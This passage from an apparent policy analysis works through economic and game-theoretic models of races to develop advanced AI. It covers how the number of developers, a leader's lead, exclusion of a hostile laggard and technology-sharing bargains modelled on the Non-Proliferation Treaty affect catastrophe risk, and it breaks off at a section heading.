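Polborn, one of the three economists behind the AGI paper, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of developers. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that a single developer is safest and that, unless the prize is large, two competitors are the most dangerous. Adding a third or fourth makes the competitors less reckless.

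In this model each player chooses how few restrictions to place on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but if they fall below some unknown level, the result is a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least careful player. Any player more careful than that one lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction.

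Slightly loosening safety precautions has a good chance of deciding who wins when there are two firms, but it matters less with four, since each firm has only a quarter of the chances. The firm bears all the added danger however many rivals it has. But in our example, as in the basic model, only the winner's system is dangerous, so extra rivals make a firm less careful.

By our calculation from Polborn's equilibrium condition, going from four players to two strengthens the temptation to loosen restrictions whenever the gain from winning is less than twice the loss from a catastrophe, both measured against losing safely. In our example the gain and loss are equal, so the same merger, with the same payoffs, would make the race safer if only the winner can cause a disaster and more reckless if any player can. Someone who fears extinction far more than defeat, as many people do, has reason to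 take seriously the possibility that a merger makes the race more reckless.

In the model, allies can also achieve only a limited amount by merging, because the player that values victory most determines which levels of restriction can last. If that player is D, merging three moderate governments into a consortium affects D's temptation only by changing the number of rivals, and the consortium will match whatever level D chooses. Polborn does not give the players different resources, however, so the model does not cover a consortium with most of the world's chips. The players also become more reckless as a small advantage becomes more decisive, so a consortium too far ahead for a small advantage to matter would presumably be under less pressure to be reckless.

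### What a lead buys

Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will probably feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a related 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that a tight race would make any arms control agreement extremely unstable, because either side could easily break out of it.

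Anthropic's second reason for wanting its own side to finish first is that it considers Chinese laboratories less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations. In tests using a common technique for getting round safeguards, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are mostly evidence about misuse by customers, and weaker evidence about loss of control. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict. Still, if the trailing side is less careful, a policy that makes it less likely to win lowers the risk even if neither side changes its behaviour.

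Gan's model suggests how far a laboratory with a six-month lead could slow its research. At full speed, a laboratory puts half of its computing power into research on stronger models and takes 18 months to get through the most dangerous stretch of development. Halving that share delays it by only about four months, because its stock of chips keeps growing. By our calculation from Gan's formula, a laboratory willing to arrive six months late could cut the share from 50 to 19 per cent, and one willing to arrive 12 months late could cut it to 8 per cent. A lead of a year or two, if Anthropic's proposals could produce one, would therefore leave room for much more caution.

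The benefit depends on what the laboratory learns while it waits. In Gan's baseline, each month of ordinary safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 8 per cent, so six months reduce it by about 40 per cent. Gan set this rate so that a year's pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, a target taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The rate is therefore a judgment. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would only extend the time spent living with dangerous systems.

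When the leader uses its extra time also matters. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month sprint. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks what pace would be best for people alive today, finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly. Researchers can learn more about controlling very capable systems once they have some to study. A consortium following this advice would have to keep its lead until nearly the end and then pause when its systems were most valuable and the prize was closest.

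### Whether the rival has to give up

A rival negotiating from weakness may still keep building, although advocates of a lead sometimes suggest that a large enough one would end the contest. Anthropic expects a commanding American advantage to deter aggression and give the United States leverage over Beijing, and it thinks talks with China about AI safety are most promising from that position. But in its favourable scenario for 2028, China reaches the capabilities of that year's American models in 2029 or 2030. Amodei told ChinaTalk that by default both countries would race as fast as they could.

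In the argument about time, the consortium can use a 12-month lead well even if D keeps working at full speed, provided D stays 12 months behind and cannot cause a disaster from there. If D gave up, the lead would be worth more, because the consortium could take as long as it liked. Experiments and historical cases are evidence of how often competitors give up, but advocates' figures of 12 and 24 months don't depend on that.

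### Whether the leader would slow down

Under the formula *s* = Δ/*e*, the leader uses its whole lead for precautions, up to the maximum, because in that model winning by a year earns the same prize as winning by a day. A real leader might instead use the time to sell a better product or to try to get so far ahead that nobody can ever catch up.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others, and points out that a country committed to racing has two priorities: to avoid any rule or voluntary restraint that slows its own development, and to try to slow its competitors. Export controls serve the second priority, but a six-month pause for safety conflicts with the first. A government that has spent years persuading its public and companies that they must win may find it hard to tell them to stop.

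They think racing weakens a developer's capacity to stop or steer development when it becomes dangerous. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that the next system would fall outside that range, but if the developer can't hold back, much of its spending on tests is wasted.

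Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the value of a narrow lead. Many people who want to win the race expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. That may require a very large gap. If AI improves in small steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A leader that wants domination therefore has a reason to keep extending its lead instead of giving some of it up to work on safety. The lead may also not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that the big laboratories cannot yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, and that a rival facing subjugation might resort to sabotage or missile strikes.

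Anthropic's favourable scenario does little to settle the doubt about whether a leader would use its lead to slow down. The scenario has American models 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. A leader can take more care and still extend its lead if its rival slows down even more. But the scenario describes the extra time as breathing room for setting rules and norms, and sets none of it aside for slower development. Amodei's plan to set aside six months out of two years is clearer, though he qualified it with a "maybe". A RAND report on international competition over AGI, which models the trade-off between the advantage of being first and the dangers of haste, suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

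The best reply is that much of the hurry comes from having a rival close behind. In Gan's baseline, with three laboratories working at full speed, one more month of delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, by our conversion of Gan's figures. Impatience and the hazard externality (the danger to others that each laboratory ignores) would together give a laboratory reason to refuse that month only if it lowered the probability by less than about 0.2 points. The rest of the motive comes from the contest for the prize. The risk is 75 per cent when the laboratories race and about 4 per cent under a common rule on research, and removing only the contest closes more than nine-tenths of that gap. If racing at full speed carries only a 25 per cent risk, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap.

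A secure lead should have a similar effect, because a leader that cannot lose is no longer competing. On these figures, a self-interested leader would slow down a lot. But Gan leaves profits from customers out of the payoff and assumes that laboratories discount the future by only 0.25% a month. A company with impatient investors, or a president with two years left in office, would probably move faster. The reply also fails if the leader wants domination, because then the contest continues after the rival falls behind.

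### A commitment to use the time

If self-interest is not enough, the consortium could bind itself in advance to spend part of its lead on safety. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly promises to go slower leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan is less hopeful, finding that when one laboratory adopts the cautious pace, the others slow only part of the way, and that their response depends on how the prize is divided. The commitment would therefore have to cover every member, since a promise by only the most careful one would achieve much less.

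It would also have to limit speed. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which they accept four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so each laboratory still gains as much as before by speeding up. In Gan's baseline, even requiring every laboratory to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent.

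Amodei has moved towards binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he proposed a system modelled on aircraft regulation. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. This would take the decision away from the company that wants to sell the model, which is much of what a commitment needs to do.

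But the power to block release does not by itself slow research on the next model, because a laboratory could use an unreleased system internally to build a better one. To use its lead to improve safety, the consortium would also have to pass the tests before training a more capable system or using one internally. A failed test would stop that work for a fixed minimum period, long enough for researchers to act on the findings.

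The hardest part of a pause agreement to draft is the exception for a rival that catches up. No government would sign without one, since it might have to stay paused while D overtook it. But if the exception is too loose, officials could cancel the pause whenever they felt nervous about D, and they are likely to be most nervous at the end of a race. The consortium could limit this by agreeing beforehand how much of its lead to use and what evidence of D's progress would end the pause early, and by giving the decision to people who don't profit from the next model.

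## The case that exclusion makes a capable laggard reckless

A pause helps the consortium only if D does nothing dangerous in the meantime. In the basic model D can't do anything dangerous, because only the winner ever builds the AI. Stafford and colleagues instead let a trailing state deploy what it has at any time, with some chance of winning and some chance of causing a disaster. They find that a race with a clear leader can then be more dangerous than a close one. This is the main theoretical argument against shutting out a hostile rival that still has a chance of winning.

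### Waiting, deploying carefully and deploying everything

Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, which goes to the first to deploy a new technology successfully. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each state can see the other's level. In every period, each state chooses to deploy or wait. If the race continues, each then has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

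A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its attempt can neither fail nor cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can wait, deploy a cautious version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy a version that it barely understands. That version is no more capable than the cautious version at level 2 but much more dangerous.

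A "version" of a weapon includes how a state operates it as well as its design. President Eisenhower, for example, authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made it more likely that they could stop an invasion after losing contact with Washington, but he knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. The next table uses values from one of the paper's illustrations. The paper varies how effective the less advanced technology is, but we fixed it at a level where an attempt fails harmlessly 86 per cent of the time.

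| Attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, cautious version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Level 2, most powerful version | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| Level 1, only version | 3% | 11% | 86% |

If both states deploy in the same period, the more capable version goes first, or a coin toss decides the order if the two are equally capable. The other state deploys only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1. In this illustration, a state has a 1 per cent chance of moving up a level each period, so reaching the next level takes 100 periods on average.

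### Why the same government gambles only when it is behind

Suppose D is at level 1, the consortium is at level 2, and enmity is 0.9. If D waits, it will almost certainly lose, for a payoff of −0.9. If it deploys, it has a 3 per cent chance of winning, which would be 0.9 better than losing, and an 11 per cent chance of a disaster, which would be only 0.1 worse than losing. The expected gain is 0.027 and the expected loss is 0.011, so D should deploy even though a disaster is nearly four times as likely as a victory.

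If enmity were 0.5, the expected gain would be 0.015 and the expected cost 0.055, so D would wait.

Suppose that D catches up and enmity is still 0.9. If D deploys the cautious version, it wins 13 per cent of the time and causes a disaster 1 per cent of the time. Switching to the most powerful version would add one percentage point to its chance of winning and ten to its chance of causing a disaster, so the switch isn't worthwhile, even though the more powerful version would also go first. D is therefore reckless when it is behind but not when it is level, although its leaders and its hostility are the same in both cases.

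A little algebra gives the general rule. Let *p* be the chance that D's attempt ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster, and let *r* be the chance that it causes a disaster. If D is otherwise certain to lose, deploying gains it (*p* − *r*)*e* and costs it *r*(1 − *e*). The gain is larger when

*ep* > *r*.

With *p* at 0.14 and *r* at 0.11, D deploys once enmity exceeds about 0.79. Only the product of enmity and capability matters in this rule, so a more hostile rival will risk deploying worse technology.

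### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

Proposition 2 of the paper compares the total risk of disaster when one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1 (a gap) with the total risk when both are at level 2 (a tie). There are three cases, which depend on *ep*, the product of enmity and the laggard's chance of ending the race with its inferior technology:

- If *ep* is above a threshold, τ, the gap is riskier than the tie.
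- If *ep* is between 2*d* and τ, where *d* is the cautious version's chance of causing a disaster, the tie is riskier.
- If *ep* is 2*d* or less, neither carries any risk.

The proposition holds if the cautious version is safe enough, the more dangerous versions carry an intermediate risk, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. Intermediate here means low enough for a sufficiently hostile laggard to accept, but high enough that states tied at level 2 prefer the cautious version. These conditions are not necessary, and numerical calculations by Stafford and colleagues suggest that the danger from a hostile and capable laggard appears under many other parameter values.

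The lower boundary, 2*d*, comes from comparing waiting with a cautious attempt. If two level states both wait until one has mastered the technology, each has an even chance of losing, which gives it an expected payoff of −*e*/2. A cautious attempt has probability *p* of ending the race and avoiding that expected loss, but it adds a risk *d* of disaster. Waiting is therefore at least as good when *ep*/2 is no larger than *d*, which means *ep* is at most 2*d*.

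The proposition gives bounds for τ instead of a formula, and at the values used here those bounds are 0.02 and 0.15. We calculate that τ is about 0.11, almost the same as the laggard's chance of causing a disaster, as the simple rule suggests.

We also calculated the total risks, with *p* fixed at 0.14.

| Enmity | *ep* | Risk with a gap | Risk with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 0% | 0% |
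| 0.15 | 0.021 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.070 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.126 | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.15, the laggard waits, and the leader waits too because it has a good chance of mastering the technology first. If the laggard caught up, both would make cautious attempts. At 0.5, the leader already makes cautious attempts, so it matters little whether the laggard does too. At 0.9, the laggard gambles, and the risk is six times as high as in a tie.

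On these figures, a gap reduces risk very little when enmity is moderate and increases it a great deal when enmity is high. The imbalance is smaller if states learn faster. In another of the paper's illustrations, each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level each period. With an enmity of 0.3 and a powerful version of the technology that is very dangerous, we calculate a risk of 3.7 per cent with a gap and 8.7 per cent with a tie. A lead reduces risk more in this case because the leader has a real chance of mastering the technology before the laggard catches up.

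The risk also rises suddenly. Increasing enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 leaves the risk at 7 per cent, but increasing it to 0.85 raises the risk to 41 per cent, because the laggard switches from never deploying to deploying every period. A real government would presumably change more gradually. Still, if a rival is already close to gambling, another hostile act may raise the risk a great deal, even if earlier ones made no difference.

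### Why the leader may hurry

A laggard that gambles also endangers the leader, which can protect itself by winning first. We calculate that, at an enmity of 0.9, the leader's expected loss is about 0.09 if the laggard waits and about 0.51 if it gambles. Each further period gives the laggard another chance to ruin both, so the leader gains much more from ending the race quickly. Stafford and colleagues compare this with preventive attack, where a state fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later.

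With the values above, the leader sticks to its cautious version despite the danger, but a modest change in those values can alter this. Suppose the leader's most powerful version wins 19.5 per cent of the time instead of 14, with the same 11 per cent chance of a disaster. By our calculation, the leader still chooses the cautious version if the laggard waits, and both states choose it if they are level. But if the laggard gambles, the leader switches to the powerful version, which raises the total risk from 41 to 45 per cent. Most of that risk still comes from the laggard's decision.

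*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a harsher version of this pressure, in which a worse catastrophe leads competitors to deploy at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions. The leader's best response can also be restraint, as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. That depends on whether hurrying would prevent more danger than it creates. A leader has a reason to hurry if it can win quickly with a fairly safe system, but not if its own system is the main danger.

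If a disaster harms only the state that causes it, the leader no longer has a motive to pre-empt, because the laggard's accident would not hurt it. Stafford and colleagues also solve this version of the model. Their example is aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, which killed more than 15,000 people as the armed forces changed rapidly from biplanes to jets. The laggard still takes excessive risks because it wants to win, and the numerical examples still show the pattern in Proposition 2.

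The shared case makes a planned pause harder for the consortium to keep. The previous section suggested an exception to the pause if a rival catches up. In this model, a leader may want to abandon its pause while D is still well behind, if D has begun to deploy a dangerous system. An agreement among the members would therefore need to cover what D is deploying as well as how much D knows.

### Level, somewhat behind and far behind

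Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if the officials might well catch them. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, but one who is less far behind may cut across the grass, because nothing else offers a chance of winning.

In the model, a hostile rival is cautious when level, reckless when somewhat behind and resigned when far behind. Trailing players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han were also more likely to choose the unsafe move, but the claim that a rival far behind becomes resigned needs separate evidence.

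The laggard resigns because its own technology is too weak, so calling it "far behind" is slightly misleading. In the model, its chance of success when its turn comes does not depend on how far ahead the leader is. Stafford and colleagues also study a version in which the third level is as risky as the others, which allows for a larger gap, between levels 3 and 1. When enmity is high and the less advanced technology is effective, this larger gap is more dangerous than a smaller gap or a tie.

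The consortium can lengthen its lead by moving faster or by denying D technology, and the two may affect D differently. If the consortium doubles its own capability, D keeps the capability it already had but has less reason to hope that waiting will help. D's attempts may become too weak to be worth the risk if the consortium cuts off its chips.

Exclusion can raise a laggard's enmity while denial lowers its chance of winning, and the two effects can offset each other. Suppose that before the merger D's enmity is 0.5 and *p* is 0.14. The product is 0.07, so D waits. Exclusion then raises D's enmity to 0.9 and the product to 0.126, so D gambles. If denial also reduces D's chance of winning on each attempt from 3 to 1 per cent, *p* falls to 0.12 and the product to 0.108. That is just below the threshold, so D waits again, and by our calculation the total risk falls from 41 to about 7 per cent.

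This is the model's best argument for exclusion, but it holds only if the denial works. If the chips reach D anyway, the consortium has made its rival more hostile and left it capable. Even if the denial works, D may become hostile on the day the consortium announces its policy but lose capability only as its existing chips wear out or become outdated. Until then, D has a reason to gamble and is still capable of doing so.

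Stafford and colleagues warn that a frustrated laggard with weak technology becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. If D steals enough of the consortium's research to make an attempt worthwhile, but not enough to make it safe, it is in a worse position than a rival that stole nothing or one that stole everything. Stafford and colleagues also consider the possibility that espionage will become so effective that great powers can keep few secrets from each other. Hostile powers would then be evenly matched more often, which would make them more careful, but weak laggards would become capable. A leader that expected to lose its advantage soon might also take more risks while it was still ahead.

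Resignation also depends on enmity staying below 1. In the simple rule, the downside of gambling is *r*(1 − *e*), which falls to zero as enmity approaches 1. A government that regarded certain defeat as no better than a disaster would have nothing to lose by trying, even with a 1 per cent chance of success. The cap on enmity therefore matters far more here than in the basic model, because D can act.

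### A consortium of two and a third state outside

Stafford and colleagues extend the model to three competitors, which lets them compare different kinds of gap. Suppose A is at level 2 and B and D are at level 1. If A teaches B what it knows but excludes D, there are two leaders and one laggard. If A teaches both, all three are level.

When enmity is low or the less advanced technology is ineffective, the race is safest with A alone in the lead. When enmity is high and the less advanced technology is effective, it is safest with all three states level. For intermediate values, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. One likely reason is that A's help gives B a cautious version to deploy, so only one state must choose between a dangerous attempt and waiting.

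These numerical examples give some support to a two-member consortium that shares knowledge and keeps a third state out, though they show only that the arrangement is possible, not necessarily common. The model also assumes that A and B still race each other and that enmity is the same between every pair. If A and B merged into one competitor, the two-player results would apply to the consortium and D.

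Merging has a separate advantage when all competitors are equally capable. With more competitors, each has a smaller chance of being the first to master the technology, so waiting is less attractive. By our calculation, four equally capable states with the values above will all wait only if enmity is below about 0.10, compared with about 0.14 for two states. Stafford and colleagues likewise suspect that adding competitors to a close race makes it riskier, because two evenly matched powers can each still hope to win with safe technology.

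As in the basic model, it matters whom the consortium excludes, but for a different reason. Here, a strong outsider is dangerous because it has a system worth deploying. Both models suggest that a consortium should be most reluctant to exclude its most capable rival, which is usually the one its members most want to keep out.

### Why safer technology can raise the total risk

Making the most powerful version safer can persuade states to use it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen the cautious version. Economists call this risk compensation. It matters for exclusion because a consortium with time to spare would put much of that time into safety research, and would then have to decide whether to give the results to D.

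In both of the paper's illustrations, one state starts ahead. The less advanced technology ends the race 50 per cent of the time and the more advanced technology 95 per cent. The cautious version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level each period. We calculated how total risk would change, at the paper's two levels of enmity, if researchers reduced the most powerful versions' chance of causing a disaster from 25 to 15 per cent.

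| Enmity | Total risk before the improvement | Total risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 16% |

At the lower enmity, before the safety improvement, neither state deploys while there is a gap, and both choose the cautious version if they become level. The improvement makes the most powerful versions safer and therefore attractive to both states, and the total risk more than quadruples. At the higher enmity, both states were already deploying their most powerful versions, so the improvement makes the race safer.

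At an enmity of 0.3, the switch happens in stages. Below a risk of about 17 per cent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits, the leader is cautious, and both use the powerful version only if they are level. Above about 20 per cent, neither uses it. Even if researchers made the powerful version almost as safe as the cautious one, the total risk would be just over 5 per cent, still higher than the 3.7 per cent before they began that work.

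Stafford and colleagues prove a similar result for evenly matched states (their Proposition 1), provided that the less advanced technology is moderately effective and the cautious version is safe enough. They suggest that partial progress on safety could persuade governments to deploy fully autonomous weapons that major powers had so far held back. Researchers might therefore wait until a safety method is good enough before sharing it, or make a less powerful system safer so that governments choose it instead.

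A full reversal is probably rare. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two colleagues, in which competitors choose from a continuous range of trade-offs between safety and performance. In that model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but the post calls a net increase in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it requires restrictive assumptions. The reversal in the table is sharp partly because states have so few versions to choose from that a small improvement can make them jump from the safest option to the most dangerous. With more options in between, they would probably give up only part of the improvement.

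Modeling Cooperation agrees with Stafford and colleagues that safety research most reliably reduces risk when competitors are already taking as much risk as they can, because they cannot respond to an improvement by taking more. Giving safety research to D is therefore least dangerous when D is hostile and already taking that much risk, which is probably when the consortium's members would find the idea hardest to accept.

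### How far the argument reaches

The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can compare a gap with a tie but not a three-month lead with a 12-month one. Stafford and colleagues expect caution to increase as the gap narrows, not only once rivals are exactly level. The model doesn't show where the dangerous range begins or ends for AI, so nobody can use it to judge whether a lead of 12 to 24 months would make China reckless or resigned.

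In the model, both states progress at the same fixed pace, so the consortium cannot learn faster by pooling its staff, and an export control cannot slow D's learning. We represented denial as a fall in the chance that D's attempts succeed, but in reality it would also delay D's progress to level 2, where D would have a safer version to use. As long as D had something worth deploying, that delay would prolong the most dangerous stage of the race.

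In the model, neither state can put more effort into catching up or leave the race to save money. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a laggard could drop out, effort and corner-cutting would be greatest around the point where it was deciding whether to. They also think a state would rarely be so exhausted by the expense of competing that it deployed early to end the race, because governments cannot easily turn other resources into research and can usually look for advantage elsewhere.

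Both states also know exactly where they stand in the race, unlike the Americans who feared a German bomb. A consortium that overestimates D might hurry to pre-empt a gamble that D does not intend to make.

Where the model has several equilibria, the paper reports only the least risky one. For example, with an enmity of 0.1 and the values in the first table, two equally capable states can both wait for mastery, which carries no risk. But if each expects the other to make cautious attempts, both will make them, and we calculate a risk of 6.8 per cent. The zero in the table of total risks is therefore a best case that depends on the rivals trusting each other to wait. A consortium formed to defeat D would make that trust harder to establish.

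If a capable laggard is about to gamble, other countries might make a race between great powers safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops competing. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but caution against drawing a general policy from them. Either attempt could leave the laggard in the range where it gambles, and a country that misjudged the laggard's hostility could move the gap in the wrong direction.

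They prefer to use the model to recognise dangerous moments. Since more enmity never lowers the risk, they suggest building institutions that help rivals trust each other. They also suggest combining rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology.

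## The case for sharing technology with the laggard in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose a bargain in which the leader shares knowledge with the laggard in return for restraint. Neither state trusts the other and no court can enforce their promises, so the bargain will hold only if each side prefers keeping it to breaking it.

### Why knowledge can work where money fails

In their model, two states can do research on AI in every period. Research costs money and brings a fixed chance of a discovery, but also a fixed chance of an accident that harms both states. One discovery will produce "transformative AI" and end the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser is made worse off. Earlier discoveries also have value, which a state gets in full if only it has the discovery and splits equally with the other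 state if both have it. The model has no variable for the level of safety, so the danger depends only on how many states are doing research.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery for itself. If the leader withholds knowledge before then, or if the laggard does any research, both states race from then on.

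The leader is certain to win. The laggard gives up the main prize, but it gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Suppose the leader instead paid the laggard to stay out. Only the leader would keep advancing, so the gap would grow. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to bother racing, and the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing again a little earlier, while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, so the two never make the deal. A lump sum is no better, because the laggard could take it and keep racing.

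Sharing technology keeps the laggard the same distance behind the leader. The laggard's threat to rejoin the race is as strong after ten years as at the start, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing. Paying the laggard works in some cases, including some in which sharing fails. Payments break down when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

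A larger gap makes the laggard more willing to accept the bargain and the leader less willing to offer it. In one of the paper's examples, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each period, and one in ten discoveries at the frontier produces transformative AI. Each period, the loser's loss is four times the winner's gain. We calculated how much each state would gain by keeping the bargain instead of breaking it, in units of one period's research cost.

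| Gap, in discoveries | Leader's gain from keeping the bargain | Laggard's gain from keeping the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 |

Both states want the bargain only when the gap is 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At a gap of 3, the leader doesn't fear the laggard enough to share its latest discovery, and would rather let it race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

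The bargain occurs only when the stakes are high, although one would expect higher stakes to make a race fiercer. If the harm from losing equals the gain from winning, then whatever the capability gap, the laggard accepts the bargain but the leader refuses because it has too little to lose from a race.

The upper limit on the gap also depends on how much the earlier discoveries are worth. In the example, each is worth 0.9 per period. By our calculation, if that value fell below about 0.33, a laggard far enough behind would give up without any bargain. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, it would keep racing, but the leader would share technology with it at any gap to prevent its accidents. Above 0.5, a leader far enough ahead stops sharing and the race continues. If the earlier discoveries are valuable enough, no gap allows a bargain. AI systems already have many profitable uses short of any final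 breakthrough, so a rival far behind may well keep racing to profit from those.

### Cheating in secret

The basic version assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also let the laggard do research in secret. The laggard must avoid using its findings in ways that would reveal the research, and an accident would also expose it. The bargain still holds in some cases, for instance when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are very harmful. The laggard may prefer to comply even when it could not be caught, because this saves the expense of research.

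In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. The gap between them then grows or shrinks with the leader's luck in making new discoveries. If the leader is unlucky for long enough, it has nothing left to share, and the bargain collapses even though neither side broke it, because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. Both sides may still find the bargain worth starting if discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable and each is unlikely to be the final one.

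These results show that the bargain can hold without perfect monitoring, but each version of the model limits what only one side can see. If two rival blocs had stopped exchanging staff and research, neither would have a full view of the other's work. Stafford and Trager expect that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that a rival could probably see. Hiring will reveal less as AI systems do more of the research, so inspectors would have to rely more on counting chips.

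### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they keep the promise and provides some of the help.

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states, including some that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The superpowers then revised the draft, and the final text commits its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager see this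 as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because these states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but not so close that they refused to stop.

About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason the others have held back, since many were under the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The historian Dane Swango also denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint, noting that it shared nuclear technology with some countries that never joined. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the United States intended, the promise of help was essential to persuading the countries that had to give something up.

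Civilian nuclear help may also spread weapons technology, because much of the knowledge is the same. Some research has found that states receiving such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. One of these studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers helped only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. Fuhrmann's finding suggests that such conditions make help less dangerous, although the countries that sign may simply be those that wanted a bomb least.

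The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. First, a nuclear power station is not a bomb, but an AI system that is good at science may already be most of the way to a more dangerous system, so it would be harder to find discoveries that are valuable to D but of little use in the race. Second, the treaty did not stop the race between the superpowers, who kept adding warheads for most of the Cold War. A great power shut out of an AI consortium has more in common with the Soviet Union than with the smaller states that gave up the bomb. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that, in giving up a technology, a minor power protected by an ally can take risks that a major power would not.

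### Why more laboratories race harder

Gan studies equal competitors instead of a leader and a laggard. The dangerous stretch that they cross in 18 months when racing, and in 69 under a common rule, is a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The common rule limits how much computing power each laboratory may spend on stronger models, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 6 per cent. (It would be 4.1 per cent if every laboratory also had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety.)

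The difference comes from how much safety a laboratory demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures this in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly chances of catastrophe added together. Under the common rule, another month is worth waiting if it removes at least 0.25 points of hazard, enough to make up for the delay in profits. A racing laboratory waits only if the month removes at least

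*nr* + *a*(*n* − 1)*p*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), *a* is how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival (about 7.5 per cent), and *p* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three laboratories *p* is one half, so the requirement is 0.75 plus 7.5, or about 8.3 points.

Adding a competitor raises both terms, because each laboratory takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from.

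| Laboratories | Hazard a month must remove | Computing power spent on stronger models | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 points | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The new laboratories in this table bring their own chips, so the effect does not come from splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The jump from 11 to 95 per cent should not be taken literally, because Gan chose *a* so that three laboratories would spend exactly half of their computing power on stronger models.

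### If every laboratory published at once

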